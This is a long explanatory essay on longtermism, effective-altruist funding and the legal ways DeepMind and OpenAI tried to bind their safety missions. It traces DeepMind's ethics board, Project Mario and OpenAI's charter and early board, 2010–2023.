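# How frontier AI companies present themselves as safety-focused, and the longtermist framing of their missions

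## Longtermism, effective altruism and the ways a company can commit itself to a mission

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most powerful AI systems, began with a declared concern about what such systems might do to humanity. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. Former OpenAI employees led by Dario Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021. All three companies work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though each defines it differently. All three say that developing AI safely is a main reason they exist. The label "safety-focused company" refers to that claim, not to how the company behaves.

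These companies and their critics take much of their vocabulary from a small body of moral philosophy and a charitable movement that developed alongside it. The companies have also tied their missions to legal forms that few technology firms use.

### Existential risk and the far future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the basic argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). It defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Besides extinction, this would include a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

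Bostrom's paper argues that a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, should put safety far ahead of speed. If people could one day live around the stars of our galactic supercluster, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives, on his lowest estimate. But galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices can delay settlement by years or decades, so a delay loses very little compared with never getting there. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

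The name "longtermism" came later, and it covers two views. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, separated them in a comment under Alexander (2022), *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. Longtermism holds that people today should treat the welfare of later generations as one of several leading moral concerns, while strong longtermism makes it the leading one. Critics often define the word by its strong form. Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, for example, describes longtermism as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions. MacAskill prefers to promote the weaker view, though he adds that both views currently lead to the same actions most of the time.

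### Why a tiny cut in risk can outweigh a large present benefit

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the fullest defence of the strong view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. As a benchmark for how much good money can do today, they use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

They then estimate how many people are still to come. For their most cautious figure, they assume that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. That gives 10,000 more centuries with ten billion lives in each, or a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) lives. In *Summary*, a digest of the paper, Thornley reaches the same total by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now.

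Suppose that some project lowers the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one in a hundred million. Expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability:

10¹⁴ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives

This change in risk is too small for anyone ever to detect, but by this calculation it is worth as much as saving a million people. Saving that many people with bednets would cost $4 billion.

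For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume that there is at least a 0.1% chance of it causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. That spending therefore reduces the risk by 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000. Multiplied by 10¹⁴, that comes to a billion lives, or one per dollar, which is 4,000 times the return on bednets. They repeat the calculation for other dangers and for larger futures, in which people might settle space or conscious digital minds might exist. The figures below are expected lives saved per $100.

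| Spending | If 10¹⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the cautious estimate, only AI safety saves more lives per $100 than bednets, but that estimate also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers have counted asteroids for decades, whereas Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists on what AI safety spending achieves. If both the risk and the proportional reduction were 0.001%, AI safety would save 0.001 lives per $100, far fewer than bednets. They call that combination unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious.

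Other objections concern the method rather than those inputs. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that the hundred trillion lives will exist only if humanity also survives every later century. Many longtermists put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 15 to 20%. If it stayed at 20% in each century, humanity could expect about four more centuries instead of 10,000, and the one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk would be worth roughly 500 lives instead of a million. With Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures, the same model gives 0.05 lives per $100, which is still twice the bednet figure but no longer astronomically higher. Longtermists can reply with what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. The huge estimates depend heavily on something like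 this hypothesis being true.

Another worry about longtermism is "fanaticism", or preferring tiny chances of enormous benefits to smaller but certain ones. Offered a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion, most people would save the thousand, although the gamble has an expected value a thousand times higher. Greaves and MacAskill count this among the weakest points of their case. They answer that one in 100,000 isn't small in the relevant sense, since cyclists sensibly wear helmets against one-in-a-million risks. This answer works for a society spending billions, but less well for one donor giving $10,000, whose effect on the odds may be nearer one in ten billion. Müller and Spielkamp of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch object that the odds of an AI catastrophe come from experts' opinions rather than from repeated trials,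 as a coin's do, and that calculating expected value hides this difference.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) began in the late 2000s around a few Oxford philosophers and GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. The Centre for Effective Altruism defines it as a project of "using evidence and reason to figure out how to benefit others" (quoted by VentureBeat in 2023). In its early years, that mostly meant finding the charities that did the most measurable good per dollar, such as those distributing bednets.

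Comparing causes in the same way led part of the movement to AI. Effective altruists commonly compare causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little money the problem already attracts) and tractability (how far more money would help). If future lives count fully, preventing extinction scores higher on importance than any other cause could. AI safety was also very neglected. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, only one major foundation made it a key focus, and that foundation spent under $30 million a year on it. Its tractability was always more doubtful. Neglectedness can also change, and Greaves and MacAskill were not sure that their argument would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on such causes.

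The reasoning applies to careers as well as donations. In one example, a young graduate must choose between development economics and AI safety research, and by this reasoning should choose AI safety. A movement that gives able graduates this advice will supply AI companies with staff as well as money. 80,000 Hours, a careers service that MacAskill helped to found, exists to give this kind of advice.

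The foundation was Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It researches causes and recommends grants, mostly of Tuna's and Moskovitz's money. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), the couple has given over $4 billion through the organisation, which has supported AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Because the field had so few other funders, it was hard to find an AI safety group without a link to Moskovitz's fortune. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, got more than 90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy.

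Coefficient Giving funds longtermist work, but its grants also go to malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing reform. GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors who took Coefficient Giving's advice gave more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health. An "EA funder" may therefore care about the distant future, present problems such as malaria, or both.

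### Three claims that company texts run together

Company statements about AI tend to mix three claims. The first is a forecast that AI could be catastrophic, perhaps to the point of extinction. The second is that the company serves all of humanity, not only its shareholders. The third, and the only distinctively longtermist one, is that the far future outweighs the present.

The mission statements that VentureBeat collected in 2023 show how little the last claim appears in public. OpenAI's was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". DeepMind's slogan was about solving intelligence to "advance science and benefit humanity", and Anthropic wanted AI to help "people and society flourish". All of these concern whom the company serves, and a vaccine manufacturer could adopt any of them with little change. The forecast appears elsewhere, such as in the one-sentence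 Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, in which the heads of all three companies ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. None of these texts mentions the trillions of people who might live later, though a reader who sees "humanity" and "extinction" together can easily think of them.

People can fear extinction without holding any theory about distant descendants. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, made this point to his fellow effective altruists in 2022. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On that timeline, he wrote, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use published risk estimates to calculate that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered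 pandemic or an AI disaster within the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. On these figures, the kind of cost-benefit analysis governments use for road safety would justify far more spending on prevention. They add that the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would also have governments impose extreme burdens on living people for minuscule cuts in risk.

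Some effective altruists reply that people can fear extinction without ranking it above every other cause. One forum comment making this objection is titled *From an altruistic cause prioritization perspective, existential risk seems to require longtermism*. Whether it does depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If we count only the eight billion people now alive and use Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low 0.1% risk from AI, $100 of safety spending saves about 0.008 lives, a third of what the same amount saves through bednets. At a 1% risk, the bottom of the range they report for expert opinion, it saves about 0.08 lives, or about three times the bednet figure. Someone who takes the experts' range seriously can therefore put AI first without longtermism, provided that the money prevents one catastrophe in a hundred, which nobody has shown.

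The far-future claim makes its largest difference on the question of speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to the subject counting only people who already exist. His simplest model gives them 40 more years of life on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, on the assumption that it would cure ageing. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

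(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. His more detailed models often recommend waiting while safety research advances, but usually for a few years at most. In 2003 the same philosopher, counting everyone who might ever live, thought one percentage point of safety worth ten million years. He stresses, in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that the newer paper omits considerations that an all-things-considered judgement would need. Still, the comparison upsets a common assumption. A company that believes AI is dangerous and wants to help everyone alive has, on this reasoning, an argument for hurrying, and it is the longtermist who has the stronger reason to wait. MacAskill foresaw the problem in his reply to Alexander, where he worried that people who learned how good AI could be for their own generation, and who did not care about later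 ones, would become accelerationists.

### What a mission can rest on

Beliefs of this kind do not bind a company until it formally commits itself to them. The ways of doing so run roughly from weak to strong, although a lawyer might well reverse the order of the charity and the public benefit corporation.

A slogan is the weakest way for a company to commit itself to a mission. No one can enforce it in court, and American judges generally hold that no reasonable investor would rely on broad statements of aspiration. A slogan works through social pressure, since employees who joined because of it may protest or leave when the company ignores it, and journalists will quote it back to the company.

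A published policy makes commitments specific enough for outsiders to check, such as not releasing a model with certain dangerous abilities until particular safeguards are in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. The company writes the policy, usually judges its own compliance and can amend the text. Regulators can act if a policy deceives consumers, and shareholders can sue over false statements of fact, but neither route forces a company to keep a policy it has openly dropped. Legislators can strengthen these commitments, as California did in 2025 with a law that required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework and let the state's attorney general seek fines.

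A charitable nonprofit has a legal duty to pursue its stated purpose. An American charity has no owners, may not distribute its surplus to insiders and must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents. The state attorney general can sue to enforce these rules, and the federal tax authority can withdraw the charity's tax exemption. The charity's directors can usually sue too. Donors mostly cannot, unless they attached binding conditions to a gift, and members of the public almost never can. If the stated beneficiary is "humanity", no beneficiary can go to court, so enforcement depends on whether a state official has the time and is willing to act. A charity may also own a profit-making company, as OpenAI's did. The commitment then depends in practice on how much control the charity keeps once outside investors have put in billions.

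A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has allowed the form since 2013. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others whom the company materially affects, and the stated purpose, but the law gives them wide discretion in how they do so. Only shareholders can sue over this duty, not the people the purpose is meant to help, and the shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A majority of the voting shares can normally turn the PBC back into an ordinary company. The form mainly protects directors who want to give up some profit for the mission and does little to compel those who don't.

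People with no financial stake in a company can hold it to its mission without relying on a judge if they have the power to appoint and dismiss its directors. They can act before any harm occurs, using their own judgement of what the mission requires. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect a majority of the company's board, follows this design. But the controllers often learn about the company from the managers they oversee, and shareholders may keep a right to rewrite the arrangement. Staff and investors can also threaten to leave, so controllers who win the legal argument may still be left with a company that has lost its staff and funding.

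### Three questions for each company

The first step in assessing how a safety-focused company describes itself is to establish what it claimed, in what words and when, because a forecast of danger, a promise to serve everyone and a view about the far future need different evidence.

In the early years few people took catastrophic AI risk seriously, and many of those who did met at the same conferences, worked for the same organisations and applied to the same funders. These ties can explain why money went to one group and not another, and they can give a funder or a friend influence that isn't written into any charter. They are poor evidence of bad faith, because people who sincerely share an unusual fear also tend to find one another.

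The hardest thing to establish is what a company has given up, or been unable to do, because of its claim to prioritize safety. Economists call an act a costly signal when someone insincere would be unwilling to accept the loss it involves. Delaying a profitable product, refusing an investment or giving outsiders the power to dismiss the founders could each be one. But a reputation for caution can attract researchers, customers and capital, and a company that gains more from that reputation than it gives up has shown little about its motives. The strength of legal safeguards is also guesswork until the company's mission conflicts with its financial interests.

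## DeepMind's founding concern with extinction and its attempts to bind Google

DeepMind is the oldest of the three companies and the only one whose founders sold it outright. The founders began negotiating with Google in 2013, and from then until 2021 they tried to keep some say over what Google could do with their most powerful work. They were worried about AI before they started the company, and much of that worry came from Shane Legg.

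### Legg's Halloween lecture

In 2009, Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London (UCL), in a unit that studies the brain mathematically. On 31 October he spoke to about 50 people at a meeting of a transhumanist society in London. The advance notice, dw2's *Machine super intelligence* (2009), listed his last topic as "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?"

*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the final slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion calculations a second, researchers would have powerful learning algorithms, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how brains learn from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI. The most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops, and a program that had been almost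 human-level might suddenly become superintelligent, with unpredictable results. Legg expected there would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning a way to make such a machine reliably safe for people.

According to accounts of DeepMind's founding, a lecture Legg gave that year brought him and Demis Hassabis together, though possibly not this one. Hassabis was also at UCL, studying memory and imagination after a career designing video games.

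Legg remained just as worried after DeepMind was founded. In 2011 he called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", a remark that NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* repeated when Google bought DeepMind. Asked for the chance that humans would die out within about a year of human-level AI, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also doubted that anyone could make a machine safe before knowing roughly how it would work, which helps to explain why he co-founded a company to build one despite his worries.

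Hassabis believed that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI, though he was "never part of the Singularity crowd", according to a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*. By "singleton" he meant one elite team working in seclusion, like the physicists of the Manhattan Project. With no rivals to outrun, a single team could take more care, but the outcome would depend on who controlled it.

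### Thiel's money and Tallinn's 1%

Hassabis looked for money among people who already took AGI seriously. In August 2010 he spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference about the moment when machines begin rapidly improving themselves. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, ran the event and had earlier awarded Legg a $10,000 prize. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, funded the conference. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for 1843 magazine, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation. He used the lecture as a pretext to get a minute with Thiel.

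Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, or 70%. His reasons differed from Legg's. At the 2009 summit, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, shared Legg's fear. At a conference in Copenhagen in August 2011, he said he was concerned that machines superior to humans would wipe them out, as Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) recorded the next day. His fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds but not the first, though many accounts name him alongside Thiel as an original backer, an error he has corrected. The fund ended up with about 1% of the company, which would have been worth around $6 million at the price Google paid. Tallinn later invested in Anthropic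 as well. Open Philanthropy played no part in funding DeepMind, since it did not yet fund AI safety.

The people who worried about AI therefore helped DeepMind more with an introduction than with money. Hassabis would have had a harder time reaching Thiel without their conference, but the largest early investment came from a man who wanted AGI sooner.

By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing. According to *Book review*, he found DeepMind too expensive and, oddly for the time, too mainstream. Sources disagree about how much this mattered. The review, following Mallaby, says that DeepMind was increasingly short of money and that its founder disliked raising it. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games, so Hassabis didn't need to sell. Both accounts could be true if the cash was enough for a small laboratory but not for the computing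 power that Hassabis expected AGI to require. Access to that computing power was a large part of Google's appeal.

### What the slogan left out

From the beginning, DeepMind's stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis told the Observer that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy and economics, among other subjects. The slogan gave no indication that one of the founders considered AGI the century's greatest danger.

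In public, the company promised to benefit everyone and left out the forecast of catastrophe. Legg made that forecast openly in lectures and interviews, but he was speaking for himself. Neither his forecast nor the company's slogan included the longtermist claim, and he described a danger for this century.

Hodson reports that DeepMind wanted to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI, which gave it a motive for keeping quiet, and that its researchers needed layers of internal approval before submitting their work to journals. Its silence counts against the suspicion that the founders used talk of extinction to advertise themselves, at least in those years, but it also gave the public very little to hold them to. Hassabis put his name to the extinction warning only in May 2023, when he signed the Statement on AI Risk.

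### The ethics board of 2014

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $500 million to $600 million. Facebook had offered more, but according to *Book review*, Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. That reason isn't about safety, so refusing the higher bid is not clear evidence that the founders cared about it.

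The better evidence is that Google agreed, as a condition of the sale, to set up a board to review the safety and ethics of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, pushed hardest for it. Hodson found that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drew up. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. A source familiar with the deal told him that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous work. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. Neither company published the members' names.

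On paper, the agreement was far stronger than a slogan or a published policy, because DeepMind could presumably have gone to court to enforce it. But it depended on the creation of AGI, which has no agreed definition, so Google could use everything short of AGI while the board waited. The board's membership was also secret, so no journalist or employee could ask a particular member what the board had done.

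The board's one known meeting took place in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014, and he was still bitter that Hassabis had chosen Google. Within months, he and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a rival set up in part to stop Google from controlling AGI. In a passage that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that DeepMind had invited the two men in good faith, and they used what they learned there against Hassabis.

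That is Hassabis's side, and Musk would say he himself was protecting the world from a corporate monopoly. Either way, the board had a problem that is hard to avoid, because in 2015 the outsiders who knew and cared enough about AGI to oversee DeepMind were also among the few people able to start a competitor. When they did, Hassabis lost his overseers as well as the singleton he had wanted.

The two main accounts disagree about how strong the agreement was. Hodson treats it as a serious legal barrier, while Mallaby thinks it was much weaker. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymous, but Hassabis repeatedly refused to be interviewed. Mallaby had more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Later events favour Mallaby's view, because the founders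 spent years asking Google for new legal control over their technology, and they would have had less reason to do so if they already had firm control.

### A promise about patients' data

The first open conflict between a DeepMind promise and its owner's plans was over its work with hospitals. In February 2016, Suleyman launched DeepMind Health, which was to build Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work needed confidential medical records. Suleyman promised in writing that patients' records would never be connected to their Google accounts or to any other Google product or service, and appointed an Independent Review Panel of senior figures from British health care and technology.

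According to Hodson, Mike Bracken resigned from the panel in December 2017 because he thought it was more window-dressing than oversight. He had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, defended it by saying that its members had no duty of confidentiality to DeepMind and could say what they liked in public.

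In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later it emerged that DeepMind Health would join it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It told critics that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that the data could not be used for other Google products. So DeepMind may have kept its narrow promise. The panel could complain about the merger but had no vote on it.

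### Project Mario

The founders also wanted to change DeepMind's legal relationship with Google altogether. Mallaby refers to this effort as "Project Mario". The Wall Street Journal and Business Insider had reported on the same negotiations and the founders' aims in 2021.

DeepMind's leaders argued that no single corporation should control technology as powerful as what they were trying to build. They told staff that DeepMind would become a "global interest company", a phrase with no legal meaning. Later they pursued an existing British legal form, the company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders and is often used by charities. Under this plan, Alphabet, the parent company Google created in 2015, would keep funding DeepMind in return for an exclusive licence to its inventions. Alphabet would also have to accept limits, including a ban on using the technology for weapons or surveillance.

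This plan would have repaired some of the ethics board's faults. The limits would have applied to existing technology as well as AGI, and Alphabet would have had a contract with a separate company instead of a promise to a subsidiary. But Alphabet already owned DeepMind, so it would have been paying for the same asset again while giving up some control over it, and it had no legal obligation to agree.

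DeepMind had considerable but informal bargaining power. Hodson describes researchers who felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and says Google would much rather employ them at arm's length than lose them to Facebook or Apple. Successes such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, also gave Google good publicity when it badly needed some.

DeepMind's losses weakened its bargaining position with Google. In 2017 it charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million overall. It could threaten to leave only if someone else was willing to cover those losses. By then Hassabis was also dealing with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and *Book review* notes significant tension between them around 2017. Larry Page, the Google founder who had originally wanted DeepMind, had largely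 withdrawn from running the business.

Google ended the talks in 2021. One person familiar with them told the Wall Street Journal that the proposal made no financial sense for Alphabet, given what it had already invested. The founders had spent seven years seeking oversight of Google's executives, but Hassabis told staff that a new ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's work.

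It is hard to say how much of this was about safety. Founders commonly want independence from the company that bought them, and Hassabis had wanted it from the start, for the science as well as for the world. A structure that kept Google from controlling AGI would also have left him in control of it. The founders did not leave together when Google refused, which would have been the biggest sacrifice they could make to show they were serious about safety.

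### Weapons, a new mission and a new chair

Competition then took away much of DeepMind's remaining independence. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis.

When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. Google made a broader public promise in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Its AI Principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Time magazine reported that nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to drop its military contracts.

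On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list, which it could do without approval from any court or regulator. Its revised principles commit it to human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but don't rule out any category of use. Hassabis announced the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a Google executive. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". Many people who fear AI sincerely hold that view. Still, the limit was among the most specific that DeepMind's founders ever asked for, and it had been public for less than seven years.

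The mission statement has become gentler over the same period, changing from "Solve intelligence" to "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", the wording in Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI*. Elsewhere Google DeepMind describes AGI as potentially "one of the greatest transformations in history" and says that its staff build AI "safely and responsibly". The company still promises to serve everyone, and it now mentions safety, which the old slogan did not. But "responsibly" doesn't specify which harms the company must prevent or which uses it must refuse.

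With the formal schemes gone, Hassabis came to argue that someone who cares about safety should have a say in the decisions. In a June 2026 interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he also warned of a race to the bottom among AI companies and called for smart regulation.

Two months later Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, with a role focused on the future of AGI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over the division, Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported. The change followed delayed models and a series of senior departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). None of these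 reports attributes it to a dispute over safety. The new job may leave Hassabis more time for the questions Legg raised in 2009, but he no longer runs the laboratory that builds the models, and Alphabet decides how much authority he has as chair.

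## OpenAI's founding promises, its effective-altruist funder and its board, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI's founders published their promises on a website and set up a charity, which has no owner, whereas DeepMind's founders negotiated in private for limits on the company that owned them. The charity's directors could also dismiss the chief executive, which DeepMind's ethics board could not do. The directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he had his job back within five days.

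### The 2015 announcement

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher who had left Google to become OpenAI's research director, announced the new laboratory on 11 December 2015. In the launch post, they wrote that OpenAI aimed to develop AI for the good of everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs, Altman and Elon Musk, had pledged $1 billion together with Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud division and several others, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

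Most of the post is about whom OpenAI would serve. Brockman and Sutskever's only comment on danger was that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". They did not mention extinction or future generations.

Their remedy was to spread AI widely. Explaining why, Altman testified in May 2026 that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He was testifying in a lawsuit in which Musk accused him of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. The judge dismissed Musk's claims the same month, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

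OpenAI's original promise was that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that wording on the day of the launch, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also includes it. The copy now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible", without "safely". The change seems to date from March 2017 or earlier, because Open Philanthropy quoted the shorter version that month. "Safely" was the only limit on the promise, and without it OpenAI can't cite the sentence as a reason to keep a dangerous system to itself.

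Only the financial promise had much legal force, because a state attorney general can enforce the rules on charities. Those rules restrict what a charity does with a profit but allow it to earn one. On openness, OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and to share its patents, "if any". It could stop encouraging them at any time, and no outsider could have sued it for doing so. The promise of broad distribution was even vaguer, because the founders never specified who had to get access, or to what.

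### The Charter of 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that replaced many of the founders' hopes with explicit commitments. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

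The Charter continues, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own. Humanity cannot sue, so the clause gave nobody a new right to sue. It also added little to the directors' existing duties. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury in 2026 that a nonprofit's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They may dismiss a chief executive if they conclude he is not advancing that mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In practice, the board was therefore the only body likely to enforce the clause.

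In its most unusual commitment, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

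Taken literally, this promise could have required OpenAI to give up everything it was working towards, and OpenAI made it voluntarily. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values, took enough care and was close enough to succeeding. The rival would have no contract entitling it to help. Only the board could have made OpenAI's managers comply, and it would have depended on them for much of its information. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and a laboratory that manages this will seldom conclude that someone else is about to finish first. Making the promise required no sacrifice in 2018, so it was weak evidence of sincerity until a rival got close.

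OpenAI continued to cite the clause as a reason to trust the company. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, described it as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the clause, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

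The 2018 Charter moved away from the 2015 launch post's position on openness. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but wrote that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Critics who accuse OpenAI of abandoning openness can quote the launch post, and OpenAI can answer that it announced the change in the Charter and gave a safety reason. That reason is hard to test because secrecy also protects valuable systems from competitors.

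### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

A year before the Charter appeared, OpenAI gave a board seat to Open Philanthropy, its most important funder from effective altruism. OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it chose. Open Philanthropy would get no equity, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment (how to make AI systems act as people intend) and analysis of future policy problems.

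Open Philanthropy was open about paying for influence. It thought the money would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the leading two of the few organisations outside universities and governments that were explicitly trying to build world-changing AI. If such AI arrived within 20 years, it thought, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Because planning ten years ahead was very hard, Open Philanthropy preferred to build a close relationship with the people who would have to make the decisions, rather than fund any particular line of research. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. Greaves and MacAskill later applied the same kind of expected-value reasoning to AI safety as a whole.

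The funder had disagreed with the launch post about distributing AI broadly. It thought this might reduce the risks but might also increase them, for example if institutions needed to keep a breakthrough secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements", because OpenAI had since written that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons. This makes it harder to credit the grant for the Charter's clause on publishing. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI adopted the clause, and his organisation would have welcomed it, but OpenAI had begun to move in that direction before he joined the board.

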